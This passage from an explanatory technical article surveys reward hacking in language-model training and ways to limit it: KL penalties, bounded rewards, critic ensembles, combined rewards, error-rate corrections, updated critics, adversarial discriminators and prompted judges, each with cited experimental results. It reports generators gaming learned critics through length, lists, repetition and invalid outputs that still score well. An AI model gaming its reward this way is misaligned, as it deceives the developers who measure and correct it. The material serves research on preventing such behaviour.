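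In two other experiments, greater capability also reduced exploitation without eliminating it. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest had a gap. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *SpecBench* used software tests instead of a learned critic, so it is only indirect evidence about learned critics.

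In the text experiments, larger generators often produced better texts than smaller ones while still exploiting the critic, so these experiments do not support a general rule that larger generators end up with worse output. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a critic, which their own models could not do. The largest generators trained in the later experiments on critics and judges had 32 billion parameters, so those results are weak evidence about the most capable models now in use.

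## Limiting the pressure on a fixed critic

Several remedies leave the critic unchanged and limit what a generator can gain from the critic's errors. They appeal to developers because they need few or no new human labels during training. A developer can restrict how much the generator changes, flatten the highest scores, use several critics, require several qualities at once, or adjust the score for the critic's known error rates.

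### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty doesn't change the critic's score for any text, so an overrated text still gets a higher reward than a good one that was equally likely under the starting model. The penalty only subtracts reward as the generator moves away from the starting model, and the amount depends on how rare the flaw was. Moving all of a generator's output to texts that made up a share *p* of the starting model's output requires a divergence of at least log(1/*p*). With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the minimum penalty is 0.69 for a flaw found in one draft in 1,000, but only 0.16 for a flaw found in one draft in five.

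The penalty therefore works best against texts that the starting model would hardly ever produce. It helps with distribution shift if the critic was trained on the starting model's own output, but less if it was trained on other texts. The penalty gives little protection against flaws the starting model has. Pang and colleagues point out that models trained by imitation often give high probability to repetitive text. This may be why their German-to-English translator became more repetitive even under a large penalty. In reference translations of long passages, only 12% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, far less than in the translator's output.

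Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training the same generator with several values of β. At a given KL divergence from the generator's starting point, the gold score was the same whatever the value of β. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would. It also raised the critic's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

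Other experiments have found that a stronger penalty helps. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but increased the win rate. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result. In a training run of fixed length, a stronger penalty keeps the generator closer to its start, so the higher β may simply have stopped the generator nearer its best point.

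The critic's score can't show when to stop training early, because it keeps rising past that point. Choosing β raises the same problem. Pang and colleagues note that a developer needs a second evaluator to tune the penalty, since the proxy reward is no longer a reliable guide. In practice, people rate samples from several saved versions of the generator.

Theory offers only a rough guide to how far the generator should move. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit of log *M* for *M* training comparisons, which becomes log(*pM*) if any given response has only a chance *p* of being a candidate answer to a new prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 11.5 if *p* = 1 and 6.9 if *p* = 0.01. Since *p* is a stylised measure of how well the data carry over between prompts, the formula is more useful for showing how fast the limit grows with *M* than for choosing a setting.

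Limiting the size of a generator's change doesn't ensure that the change is a good one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that generators with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of change instead of its size. They observed that parameter updates changed direction much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs, so they confined updates to directions found in a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved performance.

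### Bounded rewards

A KL penalty can fail badly when scores have no upper limit. Raising a text's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If a reward model mistakenly scores that text 1,000, the average score rises by 10.

Fu and colleagues limit such gains by comparing each answer with a reference answer and passing the difference through a sigmoid:

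$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer is better than the reference. Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and an overrated one scores 6 points above. Their shaped rewards are 0.953 and 0.998, so the overrated answer's advantage shrinks from 3 to 0.045. It still ranks first, but the generator gains much less reward by switching to it.

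Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with the unshaped reward and with eight treatments of it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared Gemma's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows a selection of the results, with win rates corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
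| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| From a reward model designed to ignore length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| From one model that averages several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed completely, plausibly because its limits rose with the running mean. Training with the reward model designed to ignore length produced the longest answers. Fu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and no people rated the answers, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

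Bounding rewards helped less with GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value function (a separate model that predicts future reward). Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards help partly by making the value function easier to train. Bounding also helps less with a critic trained on accept-or-reject labels, because its score already lies between 0 and 1. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku critics had bounded scores, but their generators still wrote mostly invalid grids.

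### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble scores each text with several critics, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores *r*₁ to *r_k*:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

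The mean weights all critics equally, the worst case uses the lowest score, and the last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement. This invented example has three critics and λ = 1.

| Draft | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Bad, overrated by A and B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
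| Bad, overrated by all three | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The mean ranks the second draft above the good one, but the other two rules reject it. No rule catches the third draft, because the critics agree on it.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and ensembles of five critics. The critics learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators.

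With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Even with 12,500 drafts, the gold score never fell when the ensemble used the worst-case or variance-penalised rule, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single critic needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and the final gold score was much lower.

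When the generator trained on the critics' mean score with noisy labels, the variance between critics grew about 2.5 times, which suggests that the generator was finding texts that only some critics overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 critics for each task and size. These critics had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two critics with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 texts, they disagreed more than half the time.

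When one critic overrated the text it had selected, others built from the same pretrained copy tended to overrate it too, while critics from different copies scored it lower. Ensembles that combined critics from different pretrained copies therefore worked better. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest critics, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single critics. These figures may be too high, because the larger critic that judged the comparisons was trained on the same preference data.

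Even varied pretraining did not stop the generators from exploiting errors common to the whole ensemble:

- In assistant conversations, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the preference data, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

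Annotators had shown no preference for the lists, so all the critics had apparently extended what they learned to unfamiliar texts in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but can be confidently wrong about texts far from their training data.

The two studies disagree partly because their tests can detect different errors. Coste and colleagues measured quality with a gold reward model that had also labelled the training data, so their test could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the critics. Ensembles help with errors that vary with a critic's random seed or pretraining. They help little with systematic mislabelling or accidental correlations, since every critic trained on the same data can learn them. Five Sudoku critics trained on the same mislabelled grids would presumably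 all accept invalid grids ending in 7.

Ensembles also take more computation, because each text needs several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, including critics that share most of their network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. In one comparison it cites, varying the added weights resisted reward hacking better than varying the output layers. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that critics are more likely to make the same errors when they share more of the network. Another approach is to build uncertainty into a single model, which Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) report substantially reduced over-optimisation in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*.

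### Combining critics for different qualities

An ensemble uses several critics to score the same quality, while a combined reward uses different critics for different qualities, such as meaning, fluency and length. A combined reward addresses the problem of a reward that omits something the text needs. For example, when Pang and colleagues rewarded only faithfulness, they got summaries of at most two tokens.

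The usual combination is a weighted sum, which lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in another. Two invented paraphrases show the problem:

| Paraphrase | Meaning | Fluency | New wording | Average | Product | Average if meaning ≥ 0.7, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Fluent but wrong | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0 |

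Averaging the scores lets gains in new wording and fluency make up for a loss of meaning. Changing the weights changes how large those gains must be, but doesn't prevent the trade-off.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder to trade one for another. If the meaning score halves, another score must double to compensate, which is impossible if that score is already above 0.5. But when one score is near zero, improving the others barely changes the reward, so the generator gets little guidance.

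A threshold stops the generator from trading one score for another below a fixed level. However, the highest-reward text can then lie just above the threshold, as in the paraphraser of Sancheti and colleagues. A threshold also gives no reward for progress towards it, so a generator that starts far below may learn nothing.

A constraint sets a minimum for the average score on one quality while training maximises another. Suppose fluency *f* is the main reward and the average meaning score *m* must be at least *c*. The reward and the update to its weight λ are then

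$$r=f+\lambda\,(m-c),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(c-\bar m)\big)$$

The step size α sets how quickly the weight λ changes. The weight rises when the average meaning score *m̄* is below *c* and falls when *m̄* is above *c*. *IR³* (2026) uses this method to keep an estimated reward-hacking component below a ceiling. The developer no longer has to guess the right weight, but the constraint applies only on average. If 90% of paraphrases score 0.9 for meaning and 10% score zero, the average is 0.81, which satisfies a minimum of 0.8.

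Exact checks can limit a learned score when the right answer is known. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such a reward for a mathematics problem whose answer is 117. The correct answer earns 1, the common near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and other attempts earn partial credit for their reasoning. Models can collect partial credit by repeating early steps, so a prompted judge flags repetition, and the reward is reduced by 0.3 unless the model reaches the correct answer.

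Each added term also brings its own errors. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra component gives the generator something new to exploit. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

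### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who has measured a critic's error rates can apply Lee and colleagues' formula for the true share of valid drafts to each verdict separately. If the verdict *r* is 1 or 0, *e*₊ is the false-acceptance rate and *e*₋ the false-rejection rate, then the noise-corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-e_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

The denominator must be positive, which means the critic must do better than chance. If a critic accepts 20% of invalid drafts and rejects 10% of valid ones, an accepted draft gets a reward of 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. The reward averages exactly 1 over all valid drafts and 0 over all invalid ones.

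The correction removes the bias from the average reward, but deserved and mistaken acceptances both earn 1.14. With constant error rates, the formula subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another, so it doesn't change the ranking of drafts, or of generators by average reward. Under a KL penalty, dividing the reward by 0.7 has the same effect as cutting β by 30%, so the correction increases the pressure on the critic unless the developer raises β to match.

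The formula also treats errors as random. A trained classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a generator that finds one overrated text can receive a reward of 1.14 each time it repeats that text. As the generator produces more such texts, the false-acceptance rate rises above the measured one. If it reaches 83%, invalid drafts receive an average reward of (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.9, almost as much as valid ones.

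Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this correction outside text generation. Their agents operate desktop software by clicking and typing, and a vision-language model judges from the final screenshot whether the agent has completed its task. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the model's error rates separately for each operating system, on a third of their 7,560 tasks, and used different tasks for training. The table gives success rates on three benchmarks.

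| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in every comparison, but the pattern of gains does not suggest that it worked by removing errors. An agent trained on one operating system has one pair of error rates, so the correction only shifts and rescales its rewards. Yet these agents gained the most, 5.4 and 8.5 percentage points. For the agent trained on all three systems, the correction could change the relative weight of each system's tasks because the error rates differ, but the gains were only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

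Rescaling can affect training in practice, for example by changing the size of updates. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that it should not, on average, affect policy-gradient methods, but that stability can depend on normalisation. They did not rescale the raw verdicts by an arbitrary constant, which would have tested this explanation. They also acknowledge that the evaluator's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

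A correction must judge individual cases to change which texts earn the most. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *TRUER* for a method that has a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewards the most common answer. In the last stage of one training run they checked, false acceptances made up 82% of the reward errors. They trained a second model on separate problems with known answers, concentrating on common answers that were wrong and less common answers that were right, and then froze it. This model can reject the most common answer and check the second most common, or withhold reward from all 32 answers.

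On the same 92,160 answers, this reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. False acceptances fell by 73%, while false rejections increased. Final accuracy was higher than with majority voting in all nine combinations of models and tasks, although Shen and colleagues measured it on the same problems the models had trained on. The second model is also a fixed critic, so the generator could learn to exploit its errors too in a longer training run.

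## Updating the critic while the generator learns

A KL penalty or an ensemble limits what a generator can gain from a critic's errors, but the errors remain. Retraining the critic on the generator's latest output can remove some of them. The process is a loop:

1. The current generator writes a batch of texts.
2. People, reference texts or an outside checker supply evidence about which texts are good.
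3. The critic trains on this evidence.
4. The generator trains on the updated critic's scores, and the loop starts again.

The loop works because exploitation makes the critic's errors easier to find. At first, one in 1,000 of the paraphraser's drafts is overrated, so annotators who label 1,000 of them have a 37% chance of finding no overrated drafts. After training with β = 0.02, 17.5% of drafts are overrated, and annotators who label 1,000 will find about 175.

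The source of the evidence determines what the critic can learn.

| Source | What the critic learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels | Whether people accept the generator's latest texts | Every round needs more labelling |
| Reference texts | Whether a text looks more like the references or the generator's output | A good text may resemble no reference |
| An outside checker | Whether a particular claim or answer is right | The task must have something to check |

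### Repeated rounds of human labels

Developers of chat models often collect new human preferences after each round of training, a practice called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how well this prevents over-optimisation. The experiment ran for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter generator. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions twice, a much larger gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new critic was trained on those choices. The generator then trained on the critic's scores for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

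In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator passed a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if the generator restarted from its original weights each round. This was true even when the critic learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons. That critic had no more labels than the first one, so the improvement came from labelling the output of a trained generator instead of the original one. Wolf and colleagues repeated this version only four times, and the others eight times.

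Training the critic on the labels from every round worked best, though by the fourth round this required four times as many labels. Averaging the scores or weights of critics from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest critic alone. With larger critics, ensembles came close to the results of training on labels from every round.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of critic and gold scores became more similar as the generator's output approached the critic's training texts, then diverged as further training moved the output away from them. New labels therefore extend the range of text a critic can score reliably, but training the generator for long enough can still push its output outside that range.

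A better critic did not always repair a damaged generator. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's weights instead of restarting, the generator over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its output varied too little for reinforcement learning to work. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the worst runs.

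These results may overstate how well the method works with human annotators, because the gold model applied the same standard to every pair, whereas annotators' standards can change between rounds.

### Learning from reference texts

A developer who has good examples but few labels can train the critic to tell those examples from the generator's output. Such a critic is called a discriminator, and a pair of models trained against each other in this way is a generative adversarial network (GAN). If *p* is the distribution of reference texts and *D*(*y*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *y* is one of them, the original objective is

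$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))]$$

The discriminator increases this quantity by separating the two sources, and the generator reduces it by writing texts that the discriminator mistakes for references. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^{*}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}$$

Updating the critic makes the reward self-correcting. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of reference texts and 0.1% of the generator's. Judging by that phrase alone, the best critic gives texts that contain it a score of 0.91, so the generator learns to use it more. If the phrase spreads to 20% of the generator's output, the best critic's score drops to 0.05, while a critic that was never updated would still give 0.91.

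*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes why early text GANs were hard to train. The discriminator scored only finished sentences, so the generator received one score per sentence, with no indication of which words had caused it. This was a particular problem for text longer than about 20 words. If the discriminator became much stronger than the generator, it gave all generated sentences scores near zero, and the generator learned almost nothing from the tiny differences between them. Generators also suffered from mode collapse, meaning they produced only a narrow range of texts.

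Guo and colleagues' system, LeakGAN, addressed each problem. After every word, the discriminator passed its internal representation of the unfinished sentence to the generator, which used it to choose the next words. To keep the rewards from vanishing, Guo and colleagues replaced raw scores with ranks. In a batch of *B* sentences, the one in place *k* (with 1 the best) earned

$$R_k=\sigma\left(12\left(0.5-\frac{k}{B}\right)\right)$$

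When 64 sentences are ranked, the best gets a reward of 0.997 and the worst 0.002, however close their raw scores are. To reduce mode collapse, training also included ordinary imitation of real text at intervals, for example one pass through the data after every 15 passes of adversarial training.

In one test, 62 people took 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences for real, compared with 24% for an earlier text GAN and 65% for genuine sentences. But one of LeakGAN's sentences included the clause "militants had been arrested in connection with the murder of the same incident", which has the style of a news report but makes no sense. The participants also judged sentences one at a time, so the test could not show whether the generator kept writing similar ones.

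### Distilling a larger model

Adversarial training has since returned in a method for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. They could see the teacher's answers but not the probabilities behind them. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output layer, and learns to score the teacher's answer *y_T* above the student's answer *y_S* to the same prompt:

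$$L=-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big)$$

During a warm-up, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In the main phase, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's scores serve as rewards. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, divides the differences between these scores by the scores' standard deviation, which keeps small differences useful, much as LeakGAN's ranks did. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer.

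Ye and colleagues compared the jointly trained discriminator with a frozen one, which they had trained on the output of a warmed-up student for two passes through the data. The student began to exploit the frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With the jointly trained discriminator, they saw no sign of exploitation over what they describe as thousands of steps. Their main runs lasted about 2,400 steps, of which a third were warm-up.

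This is the most direct evidence for updating a discriminator, because the two versions shared a task, a teacher and a training method. It is less conclusive about quality, because Ye and colleagues identified exploitation mainly by length, and even the successful students became more verbose. The table gives results for the largest student. A score of 50 means that GPT-4o, the judge, rated the student's answers equal to its own.

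| Model | GPT-4o's score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student trained by imitation alone | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student trained with the updated discriminator | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |

The student's answers became a third longer than the teacher's despite the updates to the discriminator. For each model, Ye and colleagues reported the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. This selection favours good results and would hide a late rise in length. Human raters provide some independent support. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the adversarially trained student more than 50% of the time and the alternative less than 30%.

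The balance between the student and the discriminator still mattered. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.2 with imitation alone, and 49.0 with the full method minus the discriminator's warm-up. Doubling the discriminator's size to 14 billion parameters lowered the full method's score to 50.5. Larger fixed critics are usually harder to exploit, but a discriminator that distinguishes the teacher's text from the student's too easily may give the student little useful guidance.

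### Forgetting earlier failures

A discriminator that trains only on the latest output can forget what it learned about earlier output. Suppose a student first gives false answers, then switches to unhelpful refusals because the discriminator gives false answers low scores. The discriminator now has no new false answers to train on. As its weights adapt to detecting refusals, its scores for false answers may drift upward, and the student can return to giving them.

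In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and an old answer from the student. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The student still trains only on its new answers, and the discriminator trains on no more examples in total than it would without the pool.

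Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score under this kind of training is

$$r^{*}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

Here *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* is the distribution of student answers that the discriminator trains on, so changing the pool of student answers changes the reward. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal reward is then log 16 ≈ 2.77 higher for A than for B. If half the student answers in the pool instead come from earlier students that gave A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward is still higher for A, but it depends less on the student's most recent change.

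They tested the method on two students, with three language models as judges. These are the averages over four test sets for Qwen2.5-7B, on the same kind of scale as before:

| Judge | Imitation alone | Discriminator trained on latest output | Discriminator with pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

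The pool improved the score in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these combinations are not independent because they share prompts and answers. The first two columns are also a partial replication of Ye and colleagues' work. For this student, adversarial training beat imitation by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the judge. The advantage was more consistent for the other student, Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.1 to 2.4 points.

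The evidence that forgetting caused the problem is indirect. In one run of 748 updates, the accuracy of the discriminator trained only on the latest output fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%, meaning it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. With the pool, accuracy fell below 50% once. Ma and colleagues did not track whether particular failures disappeared and came back. The pool also covers only about 16 steps of training, so it smooths out short-term swings but contains no examples of failures from hundreds of steps earlier.

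### Critics that point to errors

A critic can also direct an outside checker to the right place. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, applies this idea to biographies and computer code. Its critic is a language model that writes down a suspected error instead of giving a score. For biographies, training works as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
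2. The critic reads each one and names the claim it considers most clearly false.
3. A validator confirms that the claim really appears in the biography, so the critic cannot earn a reward by inventing one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on the results. The generator learns to prefer biographies that passed over those that failed, and the critic learns to prefer accusations that proved correct.

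If *R*(*x*, *y*, *e*) is 1 when text *y* passes check *e* and 0 when it fails, then a text is fully correct only if its worst result is 1. The two models therefore play the game

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;e\sim\kappa}\big[R(x,y,e)\big]$$

where κ is the critic's distribution over possible checks. If a biography has 25 claims and 3 are false, checking one at random finds an error 12% of the time. A perfect critic would find one every time, so a single check would be enough.

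This takes far fewer checks than verifying every claim. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks, after dipping to 64.1% early in training, before the critic had learned to find real errors. A method that verified every claim reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks.

The paper also trained a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B, with a frozen critic and with random verdicts in place of the validator's:

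| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

Training against the frozen critic produced the higher share of correct claims, partly because the generator wrote fewer claims. With the updated critic, the generator removed most of its errors and added about two correct claims. *RLAC* treats the frozen critic's result as superficial, which is too harsh, since those biographies also contained the fewest errors. A reader who cared most about avoiding falsehoods might prefer them.

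The critics' performance is clearer evidence for updating. Later in training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged were true. Since 82.5% of all claims in that generator's biographies were true, the critic did little better than picking claims at random. After 16 rounds, about 60% of the claims that the updated critic flagged were true, compared with the 81.7% expected from random picks, so it was still finding real errors.

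The results for code are similar, but the effect is smaller. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard test of 164 programming problems, the generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% and the one trained with the updated critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems.

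The method depends on the validator's accuracy. With random verdicts, training made the biographies slightly worse. The validator also stays fixed while the critic is updated, so a generator could learn to exploit the validator's errors instead of the critic's. The biography results could not reveal this, because FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final test scores.

Mathematical answers can be checked more dependably because a program can compare them with a known solution. *Cooper* (2025) relies on such rule-based checks when updating a reward model during reinforcement learning, because an answer they accept is very likely to be correct. It reports less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model. Paraphrase, neutrality and common sense have no equivalent rule. A paraphrase critic could point to a detail missing from a draft, and a person could confirm the omission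 faster than they could find it, but a person would still have to confirm it.

### The costs of a changing critic

Developers rarely use people to check text for every update because it would take too long. At one minute each, the 77,000 checks in the biography experiment would take a person about 1,280 hours. Human labelling is more practical in a few large rounds, as in Wolf and colleagues' design, but the critic then stays fixed between rounds, and the generator has thousands of steps in which to exploit it.

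Updating the critic also makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.8 from last week's critic does not mean the same thing as 0.8 from today's. A generator's average score can stay level while its texts improve, because the critic has become stricter, or rise because the critic has temporarily become less accurate. Developers need a separate test that stays the same throughout training and that the generator never trains on.

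The deeper problem with discriminators is their target. Ma and colleagues' formula depends only on how often the teacher and the student give an answer, not on the answer's quality. If a teacher makes a certain false claim in 30% of its answers and the student makes it in 10%, the ideal discriminator adds log 3 ≈ 1.1 to the reward for making it. It also penalises a correct answer that the student gives more often than the teacher does.

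How much this matters depends on the references. Resembling GPT-5-Chat is a reasonable goal for a much smaller model, and it discourages 1,300-token answers because GPT-5-Chat seldom writes them. Resembling the reference is a poorer goal for paraphrase, because a sentence has many valid rewordings and the data usually contain only one. Li and colleagues' alternately trained evaluator reduced this problem only for paraphrases worded much like the human version. It did not always beat their fixed evaluator.

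## Using a prompted language model as the critic

A developer who uses a language model as the critic can write down the standard for judging text. The model receives the task, a draft and the written criteria, and the developer uses its answer as the critic score. A discriminator instead gives high scores to text that resembles its references, even if those references have faults.

### What the prompt replaces

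Using a prompted language model as the critic mainly reduces the need for training data. The model can start without task-specific labels, and it can grade a medical answer or a news summary after a change of prompt. By contrast, West and colleagues collected 10,000 labels for a critic of common-sense statements, and that critic did little better than chance on material in other formats.

Developers still need human labels to find out whether a prompt works. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 50 prompting strategies for a judge of research ideas, using 177 examples that seven experts had labelled.

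A judge can also output reasons for its score, which show a developer which criterion a draft failed. It can identify a claim for an outside checker to examine, as the critic in *RLAC* does. But the written reasons may not reflect what produced the score.

Prompted judges take more compute to run than classifiers. A classifier processes a text once and returns a number. The final judge in *Debate as Reward* consists of three copies of a 120-billion-parameter model, which discuss each idea before giving it a 1 or 0. The generator trained with this judge has only 14 billion parameters.

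The verdicts also depend on the prompt. A single phrase greatly changed Llama 3's errors on paraphrase pairs, and models with the same neutrality policy erred in opposite directions. Verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite filled in eight fields about scientific abstracts, such as the research area and the organism. Two identical runs agreed on 84% of the fields, so about one answer in six changed. A different model, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed with Gemini on 69%. Both figures are far above chance, since there were about 13 options per field.

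### Grades, pairwise choices and rubrics

The simplest output is a single grade, such as a whole number from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge instead chooses the better of two texts, which makes small differences easier to detect but doesn't show how large they are.

Salimi and colleagues used both single grades and pairwise choices to compare their trained generator with other systems. They showed each pair in both orders so that any preference for the first position would cancel out. On the feasibility of research ideas, the untrained model averaged 4.02 in single grades and the trained one 3.92. The pairwise results, converted to the same 1-to-5 scale, were 5.00 and 1.68. A small but consistent difference can decide nearly every comparison, and the conversion stretches the results to fill the scale.

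A rubric divides the judgement into separate yes-or-no questions. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, write a new rubric for each prompt while a small student model learns from a larger teacher:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher model compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 criteria, each with a weight.
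3. The same model checks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers.
4. The student trains on the weighted share of criteria that each answer meets.

If *v_k* is 1 when the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w_k* is the criterion's weight, the reward is

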